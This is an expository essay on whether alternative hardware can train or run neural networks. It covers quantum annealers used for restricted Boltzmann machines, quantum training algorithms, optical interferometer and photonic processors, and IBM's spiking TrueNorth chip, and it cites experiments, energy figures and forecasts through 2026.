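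Hartmut Neven, a member of the team, heads Google's quantum computing laboratory. In the essay *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, he and the Caltech physicist Maria Spiropulu make the broader case that AI and quantum computing will merge (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026). They agree with Kosko that learning algorithms have hardly changed and that hardware and data drove progress. Their most ambitious example is a quantum algorithm for training certain wide, deep networks. They estimate that ordinary training takes about t·n² steps for n examples, t passes and roughly as many weights as examples. With a QRAM, the quantum algorithm would take about n + t·log(n). For a trillion examples and ten passes, ordinary training would take about 10²⁵ steps and the quantum algorithm about 10¹².

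Spiropulu and Neven say that nobody yet knows how to build a QRAM that is fast enough, corrects its errors and is affordable. Their estimate also leaves out reading out the trained weights. If Aaronson's rule applies, reading a trillion weights takes about a trillion repetitions, which would last more than a century at 40 steps per repetition and 10,000 steps a second. The user could leave the weights inside the quantum computer and request one prediction at a time, but every prediction would then depend on the slow machine.

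In the essay, Spiropulu and Neven are cautious about most other quantum versions of learning methods. They write "We don't know yet" about whether the theoretical advantages of these methods matter in practice. They point out that researchers learned by trial and error which neural networks work, and that quantum computers are still too small for such trials on realistic data. There may therefore be a useful quantum learning method that nobody has been able to test.

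Quantum computers might also help ordinary networks by supplying training data. Classical computers are bad at calculating how electrons and atomic nuclei behave in molecules, and a network that learns from inaccurate calculations reproduces their errors. A quantum computer could do these calculations more accurately, and an unchanged network could train on the results with backpropagation. This would improve predictions in chemistry and biology, but do little for a network that labels photographs. So far, Google and researchers at Berkeley have only shown that such calculations can reveal details of the shape of small organic molecules. Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend the method to proteins.

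## Whether quantum annealers can train neural networks

Google's own work on quantum machine learning began with a quantum annealer made by D-Wave Systems. In May 2013 Google announced a laboratory at NASA's Ames Research Center to house the machine. In *Launching the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab*, Neven (2013) described learning as a search for the lowest point in a landscape of hills and valleys, where height stands for error. An ordinary computer searches by moving downhill and often gets stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. A quantum machine has some chance of tunnelling through a ridge to a lower valley. Neven hoped for better models of everything from speech to protein folding, although he had already found that a mixture of quantum and classical computing worked best.

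Some users were hopeful too. The D-Wave user in the 2014 reading group, who was very pessimistic about gate-based machines, thought that many learning algorithms mapped directly onto the annealer. This user considered it an open question whether the annealer would ever beat ordinary hardware.

### What an annealer does

At the end of a run, each qubit gives +1 or −1. Before the run, the user chooses a bias h for each qubit and a coupling J for each connected pair. These numbers give every possible result s an energy:

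E(s) = −Σ hᵢsᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

A positive coupling lowers the energy when two qubits agree, and a negative one lowers it when they differ. If three qubits all have negative couplings to one another, at least one pair must still agree. With hundreds of qubits, such conflicts produce an energy landscape with many local minima.

The run starts with a strong field that puts every qubit in an equal mixture of +1 and −1. The field then fades while the biases and couplings grow. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the qubits, they finish in the setting with the lowest energy.

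A quantum annealer is hard to use directly on Neven's landscape, whose coordinates are a network's weights, because the annealer's energy function has terms only for single qubits and pairs of qubits. The squared error of a linear model has that form if each weight is written in a few binary digits. The error of a deep network does not, because changing one weight alters the effect of the weights in all the later layers.

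Heat disturbs real qubits, so many runs of an annealer end somewhat above the lowest energy. This is a flaw when the goal is to find the minimum, but Bian and colleagues, in *The Ising model teaching an old problem new tricks*, proposed using the runs as random samples. If a setting with energy E turns up with a probability proportional to e^(−E), the samples follow the Boltzmann distribution, and one well-known family of neural networks needs such samples for training.

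### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which come to represent patterns in the data. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and units in the same layer do not connect. With visible units v, hidden units h, biases b and c and weights W, the energy of a setting is

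E(v,h) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ − Σ Wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ

and its probability is again proportional to e^(−E). This is the annealer's formula with 0 and 1 in place of −1 and +1, and converting between them takes only simple arithmetic.

Training makes settings that match the data more probable. For each weight, the rule compares how often its two units are on together in two situations:

change in Wᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ with the data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ in the model

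For the first average, the program fixes the visible units to training examples. For the second, it lets the model produce its own settings.

For example, a model might have one visible and one hidden unit, connected by a weight of 2, with no biases. The setting with both units on has an energy of −2, and the other three have an energy of 0, so the probabilities are in the ratio 7.4 to 1 to 1 to 1. Both units are therefore on 71 percent of the time when the model runs without data. If the visible unit is on in 90 percent of the training examples, the hidden unit is also on in 7.4/8.4, or 88 percent, of those cases, so both are on 79 percent of the time with the data. Because this is more than 71 percent, the rule raises the weight.

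The average over the data is easy to compute. The average over the model covers every possible setting of the units, and 784 visible units (one for each pixel of an MNIST digit) have about 10²³⁶ settings. Programs therefore estimate the model average by Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing the hidden units at random given the visible ones and drawing the visible ones given the hidden ones. A popular shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts from a training example and goes back and forth only once.

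Dumoulin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *On the Challenges of Physical Implementations of RBMs*, explained why sampling gets harder as training proceeds. As the weights grow, very unlikely settings come to separate groups of likely ones, and the sampler rarely crosses between groups. This makes the estimates worse and slows learning. A physical device that naturally sampled from the right distribution would avoid the problem, because each run would give an independent sample.

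An annealer seemed able to speed up RBM training directly by taking over its slowest step. In 2013 this looked valuable. Dumoulin and colleagues called Boltzmann machines the dominant way to use deep learning on unlabelled data, and researchers also stacked RBMs to find good starting weights for networks later trained by backpropagation.

### Six neighbours for each qubit

Although the formulas match, the qubits on D-Wave's chip have too few connections to represent most restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) directly. *Application of Quantum Annealing to Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Adachi and Henderson, 2015) described the layout of the 512-qubit chip and a way around its limits. The chip is an 8 by 8 grid of cells, each with four vertical and four horizontal qubits. Each vertical qubit connects to all four horizontal qubits in its cell, and every qubit also connects to one qubit in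 each of at most two neighbouring cells. A qubit therefore has at most six neighbours, while a visible unit in an RBM with 32 hidden units needs 32.

The solution is to represent each unit with a chain of qubits. A visible unit becomes a column of eight vertical qubits, one in each cell from top to bottom, and a hidden unit becomes a row of eight horizontal ones. Strong positive couplings make the qubits in a chain take the same value, and if a few differ at the end of a run, the unit takes the majority value. Every column crosses every row in exactly one cell, where a single coupler carries the weight between the two units. The chip fits 32 columns and 32 rows, using all 512 qubits.

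With n units in each layer, each chain needs n/4 qubits and there are 2n chains, so the total is n²/2.

| Units in each layer | Qubits in each chain | Qubits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 512 |
| 64 | 16 | 2,048 |
| 784 | 196 | 307,328 |

An RBM for ordinary MNIST digits, with as many hidden units as pixels, would have needed a chip 600 times as large as the one that existed. Quadrupling the number of qubits only doubles the size of the layers.

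### Which faults hurt learning

The alternative is to give each unit a single qubit and do without the missing connections. Dumoulin and colleagues tested how much this would hurt performance compared with the machine's other faults. They simulated the annealer on a graphics card so that they could switch on one fault at a time. They scored the resulting RBMs, mainly on MNIST and on positions from the game Connect Four, by the probability the model assigned to unseen test examples.

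One fault was that the annealer does not reproduce the weights and biases exactly, which adds noise. Noise on the biases hardly mattered, but noise on the weights quickly made a trained model worse. Training an RBM with noise of standard deviation 0.1 removed about a fifth of the damage, but stronger noise noticeably harmed the training itself.

The annealer also limits how large a weight can be, but this did almost no harm as long as the limit was at least 1.

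Missing connections hurt performance the most. Removing half of an RBM's connections at random worsened its score by only about 4 percent. But with one qubit per unit, D-Wave's wiring omits more than 99 percent of the 614,656 connections in an RBM with 784 units in each layer. Removing 99 percent at random gave a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 200, while the chip's actual pattern, which joins neighbouring pixels to the same hidden units, gave 138. A typical test digit was therefore about 10²⁷ times as probable under the second model, but the images that model produced still barely looked like digits.

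The simulation left out the annealer's possible advantage of producing samples that are faster and more independent. It therefore shows how much the hardware's limitations would impair learning, but not whether the speed could make up for them. Dumoulin and colleagues advised hardware designers to add connections and reduce noise on the weights.

### A test on very small digits

Adachi and Henderson, at the defence company Lockheed Martin, tested a real quantum annealer. Its chip had room for only 32 visible units, so they shrank each MNIST digit from 784 pixels to 32 by averaging blocks of pixels and cutting off the corners. Eight faulty qubits made 32 of the 1,024 connections between layers unusable, so they fixed those weights at zero.

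The network had 32 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and ten outputs. The annealer supplied 400 samples for each step of the RBM training, and an ordinary computer did the rest, including the final backpropagation. For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network with contrastive divergence. They repeated the experiment on ten sets of 6,000 images.

Networks that used the annealer were more accurate after 20 rounds of RBM training and 100 of backpropagation than conventional networks were after 50 and 800. The annealer networks' accuracy also varied less from one set to the next.

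This is the most favourable result for annealers in machine learning from that period, but it does not show that the annealer was faster, because Adachi and Henderson counted rounds of training, not time. The annealer also replaced a crude shortcut, contrastive divergence, which gets closer to the exact training rule the longer it runs, so a slower classical program might have needed as few rounds. They wrote that a cleverly designed classical algorithm could conceivably reproduce the behaviour, and that they did not know how much quantum effects contributed to it.

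The method also depended on ordinary computers for calibration. The annealer's samples follow the Boltzmann distribution only approximately, and at an unknown effective temperature. To estimate it, the researchers computed the correct averages classically for some test RBMs and chose the temperature that fitted best. The scale factor they needed fell from 4.5 for the smallest RBMs to 2 for those with 32 units in each layer. This calibration would not work on problems too large for a classical computer, where the annealer would be most useful, because the correct averages could not be computed.

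By then, the step that the annealer sped up was also becoming less important. In 2015, Kaiming He and his colleagues introduced a rule for choosing random starting weights that let them train networks without RBMs.

### Faster than what?

Most tests of D-Wave's machines concerned optimisation, not learning. The goal in these tests is to find the lowest-energy setting, and the main measure is the time needed to do so with 99 percent certainty. A single run often fails, so the user repeats it. If one run in ten succeeds, the user needs 44 runs, which take about 0.9 milliseconds at 20 microseconds each, the shortest run that the 512-qubit machine allowed.

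Speed comparisons between annealers and classical computers depend heavily on which classical program is used. In *Insert D-Wave Post Here*, Aaronson recalled a 2013 report that D-Wave's machine was 3,600 times as fast as classical software. That comparison used exact solvers, which also have to prove that their answer is the best. The advantage disappeared against programs that, like the annealer, only look for a good answer.

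Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, compared the machine with simulated annealing, a classical program that flips one variable at a time and accepts fewer changes that worsen the solution as a simulated temperature falls. They tested both on random problems with up to 503 variables. On the largest problems, the annealer was up to ten times as fast in some cases and at least a hundred times slower in many others. They focused mainly on how the running times grew with problem size, because that would show what larger machines could do. The annealer uses more qubits on a larger problem, and they all change at once, so they corrected for this extra hardware to make the comparison fair. After the correction, they found no evidence of a quantum speed-up over the whole set of problems. They noted that random problems may not be the most relevant test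 for uses such as machine learning.

In December 2015 Google announced that a newer annealer, the D-Wave 2X, had solved a problem with 945 variables about 10⁸ times as fast as simulated annealing on a single processor core (Denchev, Boixo and colleagues, 2015, *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?*).

They had designed the problem to make simulated annealing fail. It is built from pairs of eight-qubit cells. In each pair, a strong bias holds one cell at −1, and a weak bias pulls the other towards +1. Early in the run the weak cell goes to +1, but the best final setting has both cells at −1. If each coupling counts as one unit of energy, flipping the weak cell lowers the energy by about 1 unit. Simulated annealing, which flips one qubit at a time, must first raise the energy by about 15.5 units, because half-way through, the qubits in the cell have different values. The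 annealer can tunnel through this barrier by flipping all eight together. In a typical case, simulated annealing needed a billion runs to find the answer.

Aaronson, in *Google, D-Wave, and the case of the factor-10^8 speedup for WHAT?*, noted that theorists had predicted in 2002 that there would be such an advantage over simulated annealing. The experiment confirmed the prediction, and tunnelling did help the machine. But Denchev and colleagues wrote that they could not claim a quantum speed-up, because other classical programs solved most problems of this kind in a similar time or less. One of them treats each group of four qubits as one large variable and flips them together, so it avoids the barrier. A different classical program, which imitates tunnelling, was also up to 10⁸ times slower than the annealer, but its running time grew with problem size at about the same rate.

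Denchev and colleagues expected such shortcuts to fail on future chips with more connections. They also had reason to be optimistic about the hardware, because the new chip, which had less noise and a colder refrigerator, did 10,000 times better than they had predicted. Tests on an earlier chip had led them to predict a 10,000-fold advantage over simulated annealing at 1,000 variables.

Two years later, *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) gave the first experimental evidence that the time a quantum annealer needs can grow more slowly with problem size than the time simulated annealing needs. The problems had up to about 2,000 variables and again contained small groups of qubits designed to reward tunnelling.

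Even a clear win in these races would be little evidence that an annealer can train RBMs. Training an RBM requires samples from all the valleys in the right proportions, so a machine that always found the deepest one would be useless for it.

### Annealers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still studying whether quantum annealers can train neural networks. *Investigation of D-Wave quantum annealing for training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025) looks at whether annealers can also reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. *Diabatic quantum annealing for training energy-based generative models* (2025) covers annealing runs too fast for the qubits to stay in their lowest-energy state. Both papers are about Boltzmann machines and related models, while the leading AI systems of 2026 are trained by backpropagation on conventional chips.

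Annealers have paying users. D-Wave (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $4.5 million and described an application at NTT Docomo, Japan's largest mobile operator. The application combines an annealer with ordinary computers to choose how to group base stations, and has cut one kind of peak signalling traffic by 65 percent. It improves a telephone network by solving an optimisation problem, and does not show an improvement in a learning system.

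Google and D-Wave have also turned to gate-based machines. Google started building its own quantum processors in 2014, and its current Willow chip is gate-based. D-Wave plans to build a gate-based computer alongside its next annealer.

D-Wave's current annealer, Advantage2, has more than 4,400 qubits, each connected to as many as 20 others. That is still far too few connections for an RBM with 784 units in each layer, whose 614,656 weights would require each qubit to connect to about 280 others. D-Wave is planning an annealer with 100,000 qubits and lists AI among its intended uses. With the same wiring, it would have about a million connections, so an RBM of that size might just fit. Dumoulin and colleagues trained RBMs of that size on a graphics card in 2013.

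## Whether optical chips can run existing neural networks

Researchers can run their existing neural networks on an optical chip if it multiplies and adds accurately enough, whereas a quantum annealer needs a special kind of network.

### Multiplying with interference

In one well-known design, the amplitude of a light wave (the height of its peaks) represents a number. A wave half a cycle out of step represents a negative number. The waves travel through waveguides (thin silicon channels on the chip) and meet in components called Mach-Zehnder interferometers.

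Two waveguides enter each interferometer. A coupler spreads the light from both over two arms, a small heater delays the light in one arm, and a second coupler combines the arms again. Waves that meet in step add up, and waves that meet half a cycle out of step cancel. With suitable settings, the inputs x₁ and x₂ come out as

y₁ = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

y₂ = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ

where the heater sets the angle θ. If x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of a point, this operation rotates the point around the origin. Its distance from the origin stays the same, because the squares of the amplitudes add up to the power of the light, and an ideal interferometer neither adds nor absorbs any.

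A layer's weight matrix is rarely a rotation, but singular value decomposition can split any matrix into a rotation, then a separate scaling of each number, then another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). Shen, Harris and colleagues used this decomposition to build a small neural network from interferometers (*Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, 2016).

Suppose a layer has two inputs, 1 and 0.5, and two neurons. The first neuron has weights 0.72 and 0.46, and the second has 0.04 and 0.72. Ordinary arithmetic gives the weighted sums 0.72 + 0.23 = 0.95 and 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. The optical chip gets the same result in three steps:

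1. An interferometer with cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = 0.8 turns the inputs into 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5.
2. A component that dims the light halves the second amplitude, which leaves 1 and −0.25.
3. An interferometer with cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = −0.6 produces 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.40.

With more inputs, each rotation needs a mesh of interferometers, each mixing two neighbouring waveguides. A rotation of N numbers needs N(N − 1)/2 interferometers, so two rotations and N scalings need N² components, the same as the number of weights. A thousand inputs and a thousand neurons therefore need a million components. *Scalable and compact photonic neural chip with low learning-capability-loss* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes this growth as a serious limit on larger chips.

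### The saving and what offsets it

Light passing once through the mesh produces all the weighted sums together. In principle the multiplication uses no energy, because the mesh only redirects light. Shen and colleagues assumed that detectors could read 100 billion sets of outputs a second and that each input would need about one milliwatt of light. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand neurons would then perform 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second with one watt of light. Each operation would use about 1/200,000 of the picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) they assumed for an electronic processor.

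This estimate assumes that holding the weights in place takes no power. On the chip Shen and colleagues built, each heater drew about 10 milliwatts. A million interferometers with two heaters each would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cut the advantage from 200,000-fold to about tenfold. They hoped future chips would use materials that keep their settings without power.

Conversion also uses energy. A converter turns each input from a digital number in memory into a voltage, which a modulator imposes on the light. At the output, a detector, an amplifier and a second converter turn the light back into a digital number. A chip with N inputs and N outputs needs 2N conversions for N² multiplications, so the conversion energy per multiplication falls as the chip gets larger. Loading the weights uses energy too, but less per answer if many inputs go through before the weights change. *AI Hardware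 Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of transformers on optical hardware that found an energy benefit mainly for large models that process many inputs at a time.

Precision also requires a lot of light. Photons arrive at random moments, so the relative noise with n photons is about 1/√n. Each extra bit of precision requires half the noise and therefore four times as much light, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as much. Light also leaks away as it crosses the chip. *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* cites a 2024 model of a 16-input interferometer network with two hidden layers, in which as little as one six-thousandth of the light reached the end.

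The fixed function that each neuron applies is also hard to compute with light. Beams of light normally pass through each other without effect, so a purely optical neuron needs a material whose transparency changes with brightness. Penn Engineering describes a recent chip that performs such functions with light, but most designs leave them to electronics. *A large scale photonic matrix processor enabled by charge accumulation* explains that using electronics makes the optical circuit much simpler but requires more conversions between light and electrical signals.

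Optical components are also large compared with transistors. A core that the company Lightmatter built in 2025 measures 14 by 25 millimetres (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). It multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix, which holds 16,384 weights. The IDSIA network that set the MNIST record in 2010 had 12 million weights, so the core would have to load about 740 sets of weights, one after another, to run the network once.

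### Recognising four vowels

The chip that Shen and colleagues used had 56 interferometers, and its task was to tell four vowels apart. There were 360 recordings from 90 speakers, and each recording was reduced to four numbers that describe how the sound's power is spread over frequencies. Half the recordings were for training and half for testing.

An ordinary computer used backpropagation to train a network with two layers of four neurons, and the team converted the trained weights into heater settings. The chip did the multiplications. Electronics measured the light after each layer, applied a function that imitated a light-absorbing material, and passed the results to the next layer.

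The optical network recognised 138 of the 180 test vowels (76.7 percent), while a digital simulation of the same network recognised 165 (91.7 percent). The optical result came from the best calibrated of three runs, and the other two scored above 70 percent. Shen and colleagues attributed the optical network's lower accuracy mainly to detector noise and errors in the phase settings. Heat spreading between neighbouring heaters caused some of the phase errors.

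The chip ran an existing network without a new algorithm, but less accurately than a digital computer. Better engineering should raise its accuracy to the digital computer's but no higher, because both used the same weights. The design's potential advantages were speed and lower energy use, but the figures for both were calculated for future chips.

*Ultrafast single-channel machine vision based on neuro-inspired photonic computing* (2023) reports a higher score, 88.3 percent, for another optical system on the same four vowels. But that system received ten numbers for each recording instead of four and was a different kind of network, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much optical hardware had improved.

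Shen and colleagues also proposed training on the chip itself. The chip would run the network, change one weight slightly and run it again, and the change in the error would show which way to move that weight. Backpropagation finds the changes to all the weights with about as much computation as three runs, whereas this method needs an extra run for each weight. To train a network with a million weights as quickly as a digital computer using backpropagation, the optical chip would have to complete each run more than 300,000 times as fast. The team recommended the method for networks that reuse a small number of weights many times.

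Later researchers found better training methods. *Photonic matrix multiplication lights up photonic accelerator and beyond* describes an optical counterpart of backpropagation for interferometer meshes. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* reports a device that learned to classify 112 × 112-pixel images through training on the hardware.

### A forecast for 2020

Some companies expected optical computers to overtake electronic ones within a few years. In 2014 the British company Optalysys was developing a machine that would compute by sending laser light through liquid-crystal grids. Its chief executive, Nick New, said that an optical supercomputer would go on sale in 2017 with a speed of more than 9 petaflops (9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) and reach 17,100 petaflops by 2020 (OPLI, *Light-speed computing now only months away*). The fastest supercomputer at the time,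 Tianhe-2, ran at about 34 petaflops (Engadget, *Desktop-sized laser supercomputers could be coming by 2020*, 2014).

Optalysys showed a working prototype in April 2015 and gave its speed as 320 billion operations a second. The system would have had to become about 50 million times faster in five years to reach the 2020 target. insideHPC's *Optalysys Develops Prototype Optical Processing System* (2015) still reported the potential for an exaflop by 2020. In March 2018 the company said it had run a convolutional network on its optical coprocessor, but it gave few details, according to Feldman's *Optalysys Claims AI Breakthrough Using Optical Processing Technology* (2018).

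Optical computing as a whole fell far short of the 17.1-exaflop target. Lightmatter's 2025 processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second, so it would take about 260,000 of them to reach it. The comparison is rough because the two machines do different kinds of arithmetic, but the gap is so large that this is very unlikely to change the conclusion. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the move from laboratory prototypes to industrial use to early 2025, five years after the target date.

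### Standard networks on an optical processor

After working on the vowel experiment, Nicholas Harris founded Lightmatter and Yichen Shen founded Lightelligence. Both companies described optical processors in Nature in April 2025.

Lightmatter's processor is the best evidence so far that an optical chip can run existing networks. It combines four 128 × 128 cores with electronic control chips. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor ran three well-known kinds of network without modification: a ResNet (Kaiming He's design with shortcut connections), the transformer BERT, which processes text, and the network DeepMind used to play Atari games. Programmers can use the processor through PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard software for neural networks. The company's *Building What Comes Next* also lists a small text generator tested on Shakespeare.

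The main obstacle was precision, because weights in a network vary widely in size and an analog device with evenly spaced levels rounds the small ones to almost nothing. Lightmatter addresses this by grouping the numbers into blocks and dividing each block by its largest absolute value. For example, a block with weights of 0.002, −0.01 and 0.005 becomes 0.2, −1 and 0.5 before the multiplication, and the electronics multiply the result by 0.01 afterwards. The processor also amplifies the analog result before converting it to a digital number, to preserve small differences. Too much amplification can push the largest values beyond the converter's range.

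Lightmatter calls the format 16-bit and says accuracy came close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. Liu and colleagues, who work for its competitor Lightelligence, report that an 18-layer ResNet kept 97.8 percent of its digital accuracy on CIFAR-10 without retraining. If the digital network got 95 percent of the images right, the optical one would get about 93 percent right, which is close enough for many uses. The demonstrations tested inference with networks that had already been trained.

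Lightelligence's processor, PACE, solved a different problem. It multiplies a list of 64 ones and zeros by a 64 × 64 matrix, compares each sum with a threshold to get new ones and zeros, and repeats this until the list stops changing. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip has more than 16,000 optical components and completes a multiplication in as little as 3 nanoseconds. Liu and colleagues give its average precision as 7.61 bits.

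The team tested PACE on Ising problems, the searches for low-energy settings that D-Wave's annealers also perform. According to Dumé, it was 500 times as fast as the best systems based on graphics processors. Noise can help such a search escape a poor solution, so the designers add some on purpose. The same noise would make a photo-labeling network less accurate. PACE is built for the kind of multiplication that neural networks use, but the published demonstration involved no standard neural network and no training.

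### Networks chosen for the hardware

Microsoft fitted the neural network to the hardware. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes a computer with 16 tiny lamps, panels of adjustable pixels that dim the lamps' light according to the network's weights, and 16 detectors that add up the light reaching them. Analog electronics then apply the fixed function and send the result back to the lamps. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds and requires no digital conversion.

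The optical machine's loop suits an equilibrium network, which feeds a layer's output back into the same layer until the output stops changing. Such networks existed before the machine, but they are far less common than ordinary networks, in which data pass through each layer once. They tolerate noise well because each pass moves the numbers back towards the same final values. A digital computer takes about nine times as long to run an equilibrium network as an equivalent ordinary one, which gives the optical machine a chance to compete.

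The optical machine holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision. It classified about 95 percent of the MNIST test digits correctly, and about 98 percent when it ran 16 small networks in turn, for a total of 4,096 weights. Its answers agreed with those of a digital simulation for 99.8 percent of the images. However, each digit has 784 pixels and the machine has only 16 inputs, so an ordinary computer first had to reduce each image to 16 numbers. This step uses 12,544 weights, about 50 times as many as the optical part of the smaller network. The team trained the networks entirely on the digital simulation.

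Kalinin and colleagues project that a future machine with a 100-million-weight matrix would perform 500 trillion operations a second per watt, more than 100 times the efficiency of leading graphics processors. They write that practical models would need 100 million to 2 billion weights, spread over 50 to 1,000 optical modules.

### Results and costs in 2026

Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, ran ordinary convolutional networks on a chip with nine inputs and three outputs. The chip uses a separate modulator for each weight instead of an interferometer mesh. The brightness of the light represents each number, the modulator dims the light according to the weight, and a detector adds up the results. To handle negative weights, the system subtracts the reading of a reference row.

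A chip with 27 weights can run a network with thousands because the electronics split each multiplication into small pieces and add the partial results. The optical part did 97.5 percent of the computation in the MNIST network and 99 percent in the larger CIFAR-10 network.

A single multiplication was off by about 19 percent on average. Repeating it four times and averaging the results reduced the error to about 11 percent, at a quarter of the speed. The chip classified 98.1 percent of the MNIST digits correctly with averaging and about 91 percent without it. It classified 72 percent of 400 CIFAR-10 images correctly, and computing only the last layer digitally raised this by six percentage points. The team trained both networks on a digital computer and then trained them further with simulated noise, so the weights differed slightly from those of a standard network.

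Meyer and colleagues also compared energy efficiency. The table adds Microsoft's projection to their figures:

| Machine | Weights held at once | Trillions of operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues' chip, with projected power use | 27 | 0.022 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65,536 | 0.82 |
| Nvidia H200 graphics processor | not comparable | 5.65 |
| Microsoft's future optical computer, projected | 100 million | 500 |

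The H200's figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes the chip skips some zero weights, so it somewhat overstates the graphics processor's advantage. Even at half that figure, the H200 would be more than three times as efficient as Lightmatter's processor.

In Meyer's system most of the energy goes to converters and amplifiers, so a larger core should be more efficient. The small chip does 27 multiplications with 12 inputs and outputs, or 2.25 per input or output. A 128 × 128 core does 64, which would raise the efficiency to about 0.6, not far from what Lightmatter achieved with different hardware. By the same scaling, matching the H200 would take a core with almost 1,200 inputs and as many outputs, though better converters would lower that number. The largest optical array of this type that Meyer and colleagues cite is 32 × 32, and it lacked the electronics to connect it to a computer. Interferometer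 chips are smaller still, and *LightIN* demonstrates one with 4 × 4 matrices, the same size as in the vowel experiment.

Reloading the weights is also slow. Meyer's system takes 62 milliseconds to change all 27, long enough to process about 62 million sets of inputs at its assumed rate of one billion a second. The team attributes the delay to the control electronics rather than the optical parts, so engineers can probably shorten it. Until they do, the chip can approach its full speed only by reusing the same few weights for many millions of inputs. Training would be slowed most because it changes the weights after every step.

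Lightmatter has put its optical processor aside for now. In a foreword to Harris's article, the company says today's problem is connecting millions of chips. Harris explains that moving data takes at least as much energy and time as computing, so much of both would remain even if multiplication required none. If data movement uses half the energy, for example, an optical multiplier can save at most the other half. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, most of Lightmatter's recent products are optical links, including one that carries 114 trillion bits a second and can help connect thousands of graphics processors. The graphics processors still do the arithmetic digitally, so the links can speed up both training and inference without changing the learning algorithm or losing precision.

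## Brain-inspired chips and chips that compute in memory

Unlike Lightmatter's optical processor, IBM's brain-inspired TrueNorth chip, introduced in 2014, could not run existing networks without modification, because its neurons exchange brief electrical pulses, called spikes, instead of numbers.

A spiking neuron keeps a running total, its potential. Each incoming spike adds the weight of its connection to the potential. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and resets. If the threshold is 3 and a spike arrives every millisecond through a connection with a weight of 1, the neuron fires every third millisecond. With a weight of 2, it fires every second millisecond, so its firing rate can represent a number. A neuron that receives no spikes does almost nothing, which saves energy.

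TrueNorth has 4,096 cores. Each core has 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a 256 × 256 grid of connections between them, which makes about a million neurons and 268 million connections in all. About a thousand times a second, each neuron updates its potential V:

V(t+1) = V(t) + Σ xᵢ(t)wᵢ + L

xᵢ is 1 if a spike has just arrived on input i and 0 if not, wᵢ is the weight of that input, and L is a constant the programmer chooses. Because every x is 0 or 1, the neuron only has to add up the weights of the active inputs. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* explains that the cores can add and subtract but not multiply. They also hold their own weights, so the chip uses no energy fetching weights from a separate memory. Markoff (2014), in *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says*, put TrueNorth's power draw at 70 milliwatts, compared with 35 to 140 watts for Intel processors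 with about a quarter as many transistors.

The design saves energy but limits flexibility. A neuron can send its spikes to only one input line on one core, and its connections can have only four strengths. Such a chip cannot make the tiny adjustments to connection strengths that backpropagation requires.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who was then directing AI research at Facebook, doubted that the chip would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors. In an email to journalists, quoted by Markoff, he called it "very limited in many ways" and said that IBM's main test, picking out people, cyclists and other objects in a video, was too easy. According to Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*, the chip used 176,000 times less energy than a general-purpose processor simulating the same kind of network. That comparison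 overstates the chip's advantage, because an ordinary processor can detect objects with less energy when it doesn't have to simulate spikes.

LeCun also objected to the spiking networks themselves. He told an audience that they had not done well on the standard datasets or beaten any benchmark, according to the blog post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015). If he was right, a chip that ran them efficiently would still produce poor results. The blogger replied that LeCun's own convolutional networks had gone two decades without beating a benchmark. That reply overstates the case, given the MNIST result of Simard and his colleagues in 2003.

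Terrence Sejnowski defended the chip in Markoff's article by comparing it to the first transistor. He expected it to need many generations before it could compete. He thought it would then be used in mobile phones, and that GPUs never would be.

IBM's researchers had run into the problem LeCun described. Esser (2016) recalled in *PREPRINT*, a blog post about the project, that the team had avoided ordinary neural networks because they were not designed for the limits on precision and wiring that keep power low. This left the team with "no suitable existing approaches" to real-world problems. In 2012 and 2013 they built small demonstrations, each with a custom solution, and then returned to deep learning. They found, to their "great surprise and relief", that it tolerates low precision and sparse wiring very well.

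### Convolutional networks on TrueNorth

In *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016) adapted backpropagation to produce networks that the chip could run. Every neuron in these networks outputs 0 or 1, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. They divided the layers into groups small enough for each filter to fit on one core, with other layers in between to mix the groups.

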